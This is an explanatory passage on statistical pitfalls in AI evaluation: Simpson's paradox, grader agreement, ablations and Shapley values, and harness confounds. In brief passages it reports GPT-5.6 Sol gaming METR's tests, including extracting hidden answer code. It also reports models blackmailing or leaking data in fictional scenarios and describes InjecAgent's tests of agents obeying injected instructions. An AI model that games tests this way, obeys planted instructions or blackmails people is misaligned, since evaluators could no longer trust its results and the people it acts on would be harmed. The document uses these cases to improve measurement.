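| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95/100 (95%) | 270/900 (30%) | 365/1,000 (36.5%) |
| System B | 810/900 (90%) | 20/100 (20%) | 830/1,000 (83%) |

A does better than B on both easy and hard tasks, but B's total is more than twice as high because B mostly attempted easy tasks. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. If easy and hard tasks count equally for both systems, A leads by 62.5% to 55%.

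The reversal cannot happen when both systems are tested on the same items with the same weights. Each total is then w × (accuracy on easy tasks) + (1 − w) × (accuracy on hard tasks), with the same w for both systems, so a system that is more accurate on both easy and hard tasks must have the higher total.

Comparisons based on ordinary use are the most likely to mislead. If an assistant calls its search tool only when a question looks difficult, its answers with search may be less accurate than its answers without it, even if search improves every answer it is used for. A fair comparison uses the same questions with and without search.

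Fixed benchmarks can have the same problem if evaluators drop failed runs. InjecAgent tests whether an AI agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, and its score counts only valid outputs. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran it on 22 models and found that the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100%. The models had received the same 300 items, but their scores covered different subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated each score two other ways, first counting every invalid output as safe and then counting every one as a successful attack. For the model with 38.7% valid outputs, these two scores differ by 61 points.

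### What a stable mean leaves out

Equal average scores do not show that nothing changed, even when the test items are identical. Suppose engineers replace a system's reward model and the average score stays at 80%. As Reynolds explains, that result cannot show that the two reward models are interchangeable.

Let δᵢ be the change in the score on item i, where scores run from 0 to 1 and there are N items. Reynolds compares three summaries:

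- the *level change*, L = (1/N) Σ δᵢ, which is the change in the mean;
- the *item instability*, INS = (1/N) Σ |δᵢ|, which ignores the direction of each change;
- the *worst-tail degradation*, the average loss among the items that deteriorated most, such as the worst tenth.

Three imaginary sets of 100 items all have a level change of zero:

| What happened to the items | L | INS | Loss in the worst tenth |
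|---|---|---|---|
| No item changed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 improved by 0.20 and 50 deteriorated by 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| No item changed, but ten have an expected loss of 0.80 before and after | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second case shows that the parts are not interchangeable, even though the mean did not change. In the third case, every measure of change is zero, yet the system gets ten items badly wrong both times. A claim that the system is safe to use depends on those ten items, which only a measure of absolute loss will detect.

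Reynolds used simulated data with known answers to check that statistical estimates could distinguish change from absolute loss. The worst tenth of the items had an expected loss of 0.80 and a true change of zero, and the estimates were 0.7911 for the loss and 0.0013 for the change. An analyst can therefore recover both quantities from item-level data, but not from the means alone. The simulation does not show how often real systems behave like this.

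Some evidence from real data suggests that scores on individual items can change a lot while the mean stays stable. Reynolds analyzed an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median change in the mean, ignoring direction, was 0.68 percentage points. The median item instability was 6.78 points, about ten times as large. Some of this instability may be ordinary variation between runs, which always adds to an average that ignores direction. Running the original questions twice would show how much. Many of the pairings also share models or questions, so the 32 results are not independent.

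If an analyst picks the items whose scores fell most and reports the drop from the same runs, bad luck in those runs will exaggerate the drop. Reynolds recommends using half the runs to choose the items and the other half to measure the drop.

Errors can also cancel out in shortened benchmarks, which developers use to save money. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) points out that a small selection of questions can predict a model's overall score almost perfectly while giving very inaccurate estimates for every capability. If the errors for five capabilities are +10, +10, −5, −5 and −10 points, the overall error is zero. Anyone making a claim about one capability should therefore check the short version's error on it.

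### Safety scores that follow general capability

Suppose a company adds a safety training step and its next model scores higher on a safety benchmark. The new step may have raised the score, but the model may also have become more capable in general, which alone can raise some safety scores. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with their general capability.

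Later findings are more mixed. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and checked whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing ranked the models similarly. Such safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly. Some may be invalid, or their makers may understand a word such as "bias" in different but reasonable ways. Either way, a good score on one of them is not evidence of safety in general.

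The same study found that one benchmark, BBQ, does seem to follow capability. BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups to reveal bias. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in a commercial model's announcement. A claim that some component made such a model less biased may therefore rest on a test of reasoning.

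Whether a safety score correlates with capability can also depend on how evaluators calculate it. R-Judge tests whether a model can identify which of 571 records of AI agents at work are unsafe. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of scoring the same answers. The official score, F1, is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct). Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on unsafe records and accuracy on safe ones. Specificity is accuracy on the safe records alone. Across 20 models, the correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.76 for F1, 0.71 for balanced accuracy and 0.16 for specificity.

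F1 can also rank a program that ignores the records above a model that has some ability to judge them. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, the share of records that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, which gives this program an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. Either specificity or balanced accuracy would reveal the problem, since the program scores 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second. But specificity alone would give a perfect score to a program that always answers "safe".

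A safety benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate with capability, since recognising a dangerous action takes knowledge and more knowledgeable models should be better at it. But the company has to show that its safety score rose by more than the gain in capability would predict. This may be possible. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, concludes that safety and capability only partly improve together, and that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by more than general progress would have.

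More capable models can even be less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it could help design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not. When Wang and colleagues put 21 models into fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information, the models with more knowledge tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44).

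These correlations come from small groups of models, which can be misleading. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, about a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Their models also date from 2024 and 2025, and they ran each model on each test only once.

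### One set of runs, three scores

The scoring rule can affect a score more than anything the system did. In June 2026 METR (2026), which tests advanced AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts:

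| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three. Counting cheating as failure fits a claim that the model can do the work as instructed, while counting it as success fits a claim that the model can get a task marked as complete by any means, a different and possibly worrying ability. Discarding the attempts is not neutral, because it changes the mix of tasks, as in the example of systems A and B. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

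METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, partly because its tests include few long tasks. According to the technology news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 were designed to take 16 hours or more. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the result may be due to the harness.

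### Whether the grader is right

METR's three figures differ because of a rule that its evaluators knew about and could vary. A grader's errors are harder to notice. In many tests of AI agents, another language model or a short program decides whether the agent succeeded, and perhaps nobody has checked its decisions against human judgments.

In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) could not estimate the accuracy of the grading in any of five widely used set-ups for testing agents. Most graded by a fixed rule, with no second grader to compare it with. One benchmark used a language model for part of its grading, but no one had published a comparison of that model with human graders.

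A fixed scoring rule always gives the same verdict on the same output, but the verdict can be wrong. Caban cites a study in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline booking test. Running such a baseline takes almost no resources.

When two graders do mark the same answers, the share on which they agree can flatter them. Suppose each passes 90% of answers. If they passed answers at random, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

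kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When chance agreement is 82%, agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. Caban reviewed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no statistic of this kind. He picked the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. He recommends minimum values for Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for any number of graders: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for decisions about releasing a system. The last two thresholds are his own proposals.

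Caban also suggests multiplying the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the grading to get an upper limit on the validity of the whole score. Values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75 would give 0.42, which illustrates how three tolerable stages can produce a poor test. He calls the method a heuristic, and it can't be more than that, because the three numbers measure different things and their errors may not be independent.

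Grading errors most undermine a claim about a component when they favour one version of the system. Suppose two versions both answer 60% of questions correctly, and the grader passes 95% of the correct answers from each. It also passes 10% of the old version's wrong answers but 30% of the new version's, because training with a new reward model has made the new version's answers sound confident. The old version scores 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 61%, and the new one scores 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 69%. With 1,000 questions, chance would not explain an eight-point gap, and adding questions would only make the false result look more certain. To find the error, people have to regrade a random sample of answers from each version without knowing which version wrote them.

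## Removing and replacing parts to measure what each contributes

The calculations in the previous section all use results from the complete system. A contribution claim compares that system with a different one, so the evaluator has to change the system and run it again. The several ways of changing it can produce very different estimates of the same part's contribution.

### Ways to change a system

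Let N be the set of n parts being studied, and let v(S) be the system's score when it has only the parts in S. Then v(N) is the score of the complete system, and v(∅) is the score of the system with none of these parts, for example a language model with a plain prompt.

The simplest ablation removes one part, i, from the complete system:

removal credit = v(N) − v(N without i)

This is what the developer would lose by deleting the part. The opposite design adds one part to the bare system:

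addition credit = v(i alone) − v(∅)

Sometimes the evaluator replaces a part with a simpler one, either because the system cannot run without it or because the claim is that a sophisticated version is worth the added complexity. *RocqStar* (2025) describes an agent that writes proofs for Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Before starting a proof, the agent refines its plan through a debate between several model calls. When the researchers replaced the debate with a single call, the agent did little or no better than with no plan, whereas debated plans helped consistently. If they had only removed the planning step, the results would have suggested that planning helps, but not that the benefit depended on how the plan was made.

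The evaluator can also replace a part with a perfect one to measure how much improving that part alone could raise the score. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) does this for agents that enter machine-learning competitions. Such an agent produces many candidate solutions and submits the one that did best on its own validation data. A perfect selector would submit the one with the best hidden test score. One agent that made independent attempts beat 64.2% of human entries on average, and perfect selection would have raised this to 71.0%. An agent that worked in one long session would have gained only 1.9 points. Both figures somewhat overstate what better selection could achieve, because the best candidate's test score is partly due to luck.

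To find out how parts affect one another, the evaluator has to test combinations. For two parts, the interaction defined in the first section is

interaction = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

It is negative when the parts overlap and positive when they need each other.

| Design | Question it answers | Versions to test | With 5 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one part | What would the system lose without it? | n + 1 | 6 |
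| Add one part | What does it bring to the bare system? | n + 1 | 6 |
| Swap in a simpler part | Is the sophisticated version worth having? | n + 1 | 6 |
| Swap in a perfect part | How much could improving it add? | n + 1 | 6 |
| Test all combinations | Which parts overlap or need each other? | 2ⁿ | 32 |
| Average over orders of addition (Shapley value) | How should the parts share the total gain? | 2ⁿ, or fewer with sampling | 32 |

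The number of versions matters because each can take a lot of computing time to test. MLE-Bench, the usual test for machine-learning agents, consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions. Running one version three times on each competition, for 24 hours per run on one graphics processor, takes 5,400 processor-hours. Six versions take 32,400 processor-hours, and 32 versions take 172,800.

A compromise that requires fewer tests is to run only the bare system, each part alone and each pair, which makes 16 versions for five parts. This misses effects that appear only when three or more parts are present. In *HyperSHAP*, Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) studied combinations of hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training a model. They found some interactions among three or more settings, but small groups of settings explained most of the improvement, though the same may not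 be true of an agent's parts.

### Two systems in which the designs disagree

Suppose a system has two search tools, A and B, that mostly find the same documents. In another system, A finds web pages and B reads them, so neither is useful alone.

| | Parts that overlap | Parts that need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 50 | 50 |
| Score with A alone | 60 | 50 |
| Score with B alone | 60 | 50 |
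| Score with both | 61 | 60 |
| Removal credit for each part | 1 | 10 |
| Addition credit for each part | 10 | 0 |
| Shapley credit for each part | 5.5 | 5 |
| Interaction | −9 | +10 |

When two parts overlap, removing either one barely lowers the score, because the other can do the same job. A developer who deleted both because removing each alone lost only 1 point would lose 11. When two parts need each other, removing either one loses the full 10 points, so their credits add up to 20 when the total gain is only 10. Adding either part alone to a system with neither doesn't raise the score.

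"A contributes 10 points" is therefore incomplete. The writer should name the two systems compared, as in "A adds 10 points to the bare system" or "the complete system loses 1 point without A".

If the drops in score from removing each part add up to an implausibly large total, that is a warning sign that the parts don't work independently. *Write Once, Plan Many* (2026) removed four parts of a visual planning system, and each removal lowered the success rate by between 19.7 and 36.7 percentage points. The four drops add up to at least 95.8 points. If the parts worked independently, the system would have to fail at almost every task without them and succeed at almost every task with them. It is more likely that some of the parts depend on each other. The drops also varied with the tasks. Removing the renderer lowered the success rate by 67.0 points in three-dimensional continuous environments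 but had no effect in two-dimensional discrete ones.

The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, is a way to divide the whole gain among the parts. Imagine adding the parts to the bare system one at a time, in every possible order. A part's Shapley value is the average increase in the score when it joins:

Shapley credit for i = average over all n! orders of [v(earlier parts and i) − v(earlier parts)]

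Two parts can be added in two orders. In the overlapping system, A adds 10 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, which averages 5.5. In the other system, it adds 0 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, which averages 5. Adding an equal share of every interaction a part is involved in to its addition credit gives the same results, 10 − 9/2 = 5.5 for the overlapping system and 0 + 10/2 = 5 for the other.

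As Wever and colleagues explain, the Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions:

- The credits add up to the whole gain.
- Parts that make equal contributions get equal credit.
- A part that never changes the score gets none.
- If the score is a weighted sum of other scores, so are the credits.

These conditions make the Shapley value a fair way to share credit, but less useful for deciding what to build. No change to the overlapping system adds or removes 5.5 points. The two systems also have nearly the same Shapley values even though their parts interact in opposite ways, so an evaluator who reports Shapley values should report the interactions too.

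Interactions are harder to measure than differences because they combine the random errors of four scores rather than two. If each score has a standard error s and the errors are independent, the standard error is √2 × s for a difference and 2 × s for an interaction. With accuracy near 55%, an interaction must be about 6 points to be statistically significant on 1,000 questions. On 100 questions it must be about 20 points, so neither interaction in the table would be significant.

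A negative interaction also doesn't prove that two parts do the same job. Suppose a system scores 60%, and each part independently corrects half of whatever errors remain. Either part alone raises the score to 80%, and both together raise it to 90%. The interaction is −10 points only because the first part leaves fewer errors for the second to correct.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Developers usually tune a system with all its parts in place. If they remove a part and keep the old settings, the score may fall partly because those settings no longer suit the system. Brilliantov and colleagues found a clear example when they ran MLEvolve, an agent that explores a tree of candidate programs, with every language model set to its longest reasoning. This setting made each step so slow with DeepSeek V4 Flash that MLEvolve completed only 18.5 steps per run and won no medals in ten competitions.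 At medium effort, which they used in their main comparison, it completed 62.8 steps per run and won medals in 25% of runs.

To allow for retuning, the evaluator can define v(S) as the best score the parts in S reach after tuning. Wever and colleagues use a definition like this for hyperparameters. The evaluator should tune on different tasks from those used for the comparison. To measure what would happen if a part suddenly failed, the evaluator should keep the old settings.

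Versions should also have equal computing resources. A debate between model calls uses more computation than a single call, so a simpler agent might do just as well if it used the same amount for extra attempts. Comparisons with published scores rarely control for this. *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (Fu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agent, Iris, won medals in 64.9% of MLE-Bench runs with a 12-hour limit, the highest rate among the systems compared. But the other systems' MLE-Bench scores came from papers and a public leaderboard, and some of those systems had run for 24 hours. Iris did well, but the ranking can't show how much of that result came from its design.

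Agents given the same time limit can still cost different amounts to run. With the model GLM 5.2, Brilliantov and colleagues' agent used about $12.12 of model computation per run, compared with $1.95 for a rival called AiScientist. The hardware cost more than either, at $24 to $85 for 24 hours.

Because results vary randomly, each experiment should be run several times, each time with a different seed (the number that starts a program's random choices). Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, suggests at least 10 seeds and preferably 30. He also warns against counting a million measurements from one run as a million independent results. They amount to one result, and treating them as independent can make the uncertainty look far too small.

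Brilliantov and colleagues use paired comparisons, as in the previous section, and calculate confidence intervals by resampling the seeds while keeping the competitions fixed. The intervals therefore show how much the results might change in new runs on the same competitions, but the uncertainty about other competitions is larger.

Testing many parts raises the risk of false positives, just as testing many subjects does. Brilliantov and colleagues list 12 comparisons between versions of their main agent, with ordinary 95% intervals. If the comparisons were independent and none of the differences between versions had any effect, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false positive on a given measure. In a separate set of six comparisons, a tool for finding published models improved an agent's average rank by 1.93 percentile points, with an interval from 0.003 to 3.85. That result would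 not be statistically significant after the Bonferroni correction described in the previous section.

A claim about why a part helps also needs a placebo control, such as random rewards or a randomised sparse autoencoder. For an agent's memory, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing at least three versions: the proposed memory, no memory, and a raw record of earlier work that no model has condensed into lessons. If the proposed memory beats no memory but only matches the raw record, the recorded information helps but condensing it doesn't.

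A placebo must also be harmless. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a memory of past tasks and a graph of workflow steps, and updates both with a structured procedure. It scored 83.1. With the same memory and graph but a generic update procedure, it scored 73.4, so the researchers concluded that having a memory and a graph did not by itself explain the gain. But the agent scored higher than 73.4 when either part was removed: 77.3 with no memory and 79.5 with no graph. The generic procedure may therefore have filled the memory and graph with misleading material, in which case the 9.7-point drop overstates the value of the structured procedure.

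### How PPO came to beat an older method

A case from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, shows why an ablation should include minor parts. For some years, researchers thought proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method for training a policy, was better than an earlier method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). PPO's distinctive idea is *clipping*, which discourages any single update from changing the policy too much. Its standard code also contained details that seemed secondary, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate.

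In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of the method from that of the implementation details. They tested PPO and TRPO, each with and without the details, which covered all four combinations. The details accounted for most of PPO's advantage in reward. PPO with the details but no clipping also did better than PPO with clipping but no details.

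PPO's standard code did outperform TRPO's, but clipping accounted for little of the difference, and comparing the two programs as released could not have shown that.

### Which parts of a machine-learning agent matter

Two studies from 2026 apply these designs to agents that enter Kaggle competitions. Developers usually add several parts to such agents at once, such as separate planners, memories and teams of specialised subagents, so the overall scores do not show which additions helped.

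*Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes one agent with parts that its developers could switch on and off. They ran it about 4,000 times across 100 competitions, 75 from MLE-Bench and 25 from a new live benchmark called K-LIVE, always with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. The baseline is a single agent that writes code, runs it and revises it for up to ten rounds. On MLE-Bench it can also look up documentation and solutions to similar problems.

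The version submitted for review gives these results:

| Version | MLE-Bench | K-LIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.4 | 81.3 |
| One round, no revision | −33.7 | −34.1 |
| No retrieval | −11.2 | Not tested |
| Three specialised agents instead of one | −8.3 | −8.5 |
| Memory added | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| Planning added | +0.7 | +0.6 |

Revision contributed more than all the other parts combined. The gains from memory and planning were not statistically significant. A team of agents with fixed roles (one explored the data, one built the model and one checked the result) did worse than a single agent, and the researchers traced its failures to coordination overhead. When the number of rounds was reduced to three or five, the team still scored about 9 points lower than a single agent.

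The researchers also tested the additions in pairs and all three together, so we can calculate Shapley values on MLE-Bench. The pairs changed the baseline score by −7.2 (team and memory), −7.6 (team and planning) and +0.8 (memory and planning), and all three together changed it by −9.3. The Shapley values are −8.95 for the team, +0.10 for memory and −0.45 for planning, which sum to −9.3. The interactions between pairs are small, at −0.3, 0.0 and −1.3 in the same order.

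The measured effect of memory changes sign depending on the comparison. Adding memory to the baseline raises the score by 1.4 points, but removing it from the version with all three additions also raises the score, by 1.7. Neither figure is reliable, because the paper lists another version with "all components" that seems to have the same parts as the version with three additions, yet it scored 38.7 instead of 43.1. Unless the two differ in a way the paper doesn't describe, chance alone can move a score by 4.4 points, which is more than the measured effect of memory or planning.

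The result for revision is too large to be chance, but its explanation is less certain. The one-round version used 2.1 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per run, while the baseline used 17.6 million. Some of the 34 points may therefore come from more attempts rather than from learning from feedback. According to the paper's summary, revision mostly protects against faulty first drafts. Several independent drafts could give some of the same protection, so a fairer test would let the one-round agent make several attempts and choose the best.

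K-LIVE helps to rule out memorised solutions as the reason for the results, but only partly. Thirteen of its competitions were still running and had data newer than the model's training, while the other 12 are permanent competitions with public solutions. The effects on K-LIVE were similar to those on MLE-Bench. No such check exists for retrieval, so its 11.2 points on past competitions may come largely from looking up published answers.

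Brilliantov and colleagues used newer models and different starting points. Their largest effect came from letting the model read files and run commands, instead of writing a program in a chat and receiving any error messages. They then compared ways of organising repeated sessions over 24 hours, such as always improving the latest solution, exploring a tree of solutions or starting over each time. No method was significantly better than another. The largest difference was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.6.

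They next gave a single agent, which they call Malena, one continuous 24-hour session and changed its parts one or two at a time:

| Change to the single-session agent | Change in medal rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage it to delegate to subagents | −10.5 | −22.0 to +1.0 |
| Run three agents in parallel | −3.3 | −14.9 to +8.2 |
| Run three in parallel that can send messages | −22.4 | −33.7 to −10.8 |
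| Add reminders of the time | −10.6 | −17.9 to −3.7 |
| Remove the tool for background jobs | +2.6 | −4.7 to +10.2 |
| Remove that tool and the one that reports time and hardware | −8.9 | −15.9 to −1.7 |

The first three rows come from 14 competitions of middling difficulty and the rest from 29.

The last two rows don't cover every combination of the tools. Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that the agent needs the tool that reports the time. With the jobs tool already removed, removing the time tool did lower the score by 11.5 points, from 62.1% to 50.6%. But they never removed the time tool alone, so the interaction between the two tools is unknown.

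The same figures also complicate their conclusion that strong models can direct their own search. Their evidence is that Malena's medal rate was 6.6 points higher than that of the best methods for organising separate sessions. But Malena had the two tools, which the separate sessions lacked. Without the tools, Malena's rate was 50.6%, slightly below the roughly 52.8% of those methods. A long session may be an advantage only when the agent can keep track of time.

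Small improvements can also add up. In shorter sessions, giving the agent a bundle of tools and instructions raised its average rank by 2.8 percentile points (interval 0.7 to 4.8), although most of the items had no significant effect alone. The items' separate effects sum to 3.9 points, more than the effect of the bundle, so this result doesn't show that the items need each other.

Brilliantov and colleagues compared Malena with four published agents under the same conditions. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of runs, against 47.1% for the best rival (a difference of 15.4 points, interval 8.7 to 21.9). With Kimi K3, another strong model, it only equalled a rival called Arbor (interval −5.6 to +5.6). With Gemma 4 31B, the weakest model in the comparison, another rival, MLEvolve, had an average rank 10.5 percentile points higher than Malena's (interval 6.4 to 14.7). So how much the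 software contributes depends on the model. Malena is their own system, which could have biased the comparison, but they fixed faults in the rivals and tried alternative settings for three of them.

Both studies found that an agent gains most from running its code and responding to the result, and that using teams of agents helps little or hurts performance. Their findings on repetition differ. In the ICML paper, extra rounds of revision greatly raised the score, while Brilliantov and colleagues found no significant difference between refining the latest solution and starting over (0.5 percentile points, interval −3.3 to 4.7). These results are compatible because each session in the Brilliantov study already included running and correcting code, which left less for an outer loop to add.

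Neither study shows that coordination is useless, because each tested only a few simple arrangements, mostly on the same benchmark. Some of the intervals are also wide. In 12-hour sessions with time reminders, encouraging delegation changed the medal rate by +4.0 points, with an interval from −6.0 to +14.4, so a substantial benefit is still possible.

Developers' own ablations often seem more favourable. *KompeteAI* (2025) removed three parts of its agent in turn and called all the major components crucial. On an easier portion of MLE-Bench, the score fell from 47.6% to 45.1% without retrieval, 41.6% without the model that predicts which ideas are promising, and 38.5% without the step that merges partial solutions. The claim may be correct. But if the developers built the parts to work together, removing each one would make it look important even if a much simpler agent could match the whole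 system. Only a comparison with such an agent would show whether it could.

### Whether language models can plan ablations

Choosing what to remove or replace takes some understanding of the method. Abramovich and Chechik's AblationBench tests whether language models have this understanding. Its task of planning ablations uses 230 ablations from 83 published papers, and its task of spotting missing ones uses reviewers' requests on 350 conference submissions. GPT-5.4, the best model tested, found 45% of the ablations on average across the two tasks, though newer models may do better. Models did no better working as agents, with tools and several steps, than they did with a single prompt.

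Models were much better at proposing removals than replacements, even though 59% of the ablations in the published papers modified a part and 41% removed one. When models suggested a modification, they often just varied a numerical setting. Proposing a useful replacement requires knowing what else could serve the same function.

Ten doctoral students in machine learning tried the planning task on one paper each and reached an F1 of about 0.65, against about 0.42 for GPT-5.4. More of the students' proposals matched what the papers' authors had done. The students picked their papers from a list of 15, so they may have chosen familiar subjects. A group of language models graded the proposals and agreed only moderately with human graders (a kappa of 0.62).

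A proposal counts as correct only if the paper's authors ran that ablation or a reviewer asked for it, so a model could lose marks for a good idea that nobody else had. In a sample of 105 proposals from GPT-5.4, seven were good ideas marked wrong for this reason, and 58 matched ablations the authors had run.

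## Separating the model from the software around it

Developers often announce a new language model with a score from an agent, which is a model running inside software called a harness. If the harness is new too, the score can't show whether the model or the harness produced the gain. Most experiments on agents in the previous section kept the model fixed and changed its software. To test a claim about a model, an evaluator changes the model and keeps the software fixed, but the result can depend on which software they use.

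### How a model and a harness produce one score

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) describes a harness as a loop. At each step, the harness builds the context, the text the model receives. The model replies with an action, such as a command or a tool call. The harness carries out the action, records the result and either stops or starts the next step. The model therefore receives only the part of the task's history that the harness puts in the context.

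Long tasks produce more text than a model can read at once, so many harnesses have the model summarise older material. Wang, Zhao and Ding turned off the summaries in their own harness and tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 24 hospital administration tasks in a web browser. The text exceeded the model's limit in 67 of 72 runs, and the success rate fell from 44% to about 5%.

The way a harness presents tools also matters. Some harnesses save space by hiding the tools behind a search function. Qwen found the tools it needed but called them by name instead of through the special command the harness required. This happened in 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculations, and Qwen used three times as many tokens for the same score.

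The harness also affects whether a run ends with an answer. Each run had a one-hour limit. On the clinical calculations, Qwen ran out of time in 50 of 96 runs in a harness called ZeroClaw, but it usually produced an answer in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Across five models and two kinds of question, the share of runs with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points. On the questions answered in every harness, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten comparisons. A low score in this study therefore often reflected unfinished runs and was weak evidence that the model knew little medicine.

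In extreme cases, the harness completes the task and the model contributes almost nothing. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this in their own benchmark, which asks agents to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The standard harness repeated failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The grader also gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. When the researchers left the decisions to the model and repaired the grader, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

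They conclude from this that, in general, a score is evidence of how well a model makes certain decisions only if the harness leaves those decisions to the model. Running a script with no model in it is an easy way to check whether it does.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with human players. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, publishes some of the games and keeps others, called the Semi-Private set, back for official tests.

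OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In July 2026 the company published its own explanation, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The official harness showed the model its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but discarded its private reasoning after every action. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. Sol therefore had to interpret the game afresh at each move, and in a long game it could no longer see its early moves.

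OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. *Compaction* summarises an overlong conversation instead of deleting its beginning. With both settings, Sol scored 38.3% on these games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI gave no score for either setting alone. It had also moved the test to a newer programming interface and changed the length limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, which it considers nearly the same for this benchmark. The 25-point gain can therefore only be attributed to all these changes together. Measuring how much each setting contributed would require testing at least two more versions, one with only retained reasoning and one with only compaction.

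In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The *Standard* harness is the same for every developer's models, and it carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are again retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra on the Semi-Private set at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

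| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gain (points) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
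| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two scores most people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six in their column and come from different effort levels. When the effort level is the same, the adapter adds between 35.9 points (at max effort) and 80.5 points (at low effort), and it costs less at every level. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, each score comes from a single run, so nobody can tell from this table whether Astra really does better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with a little.

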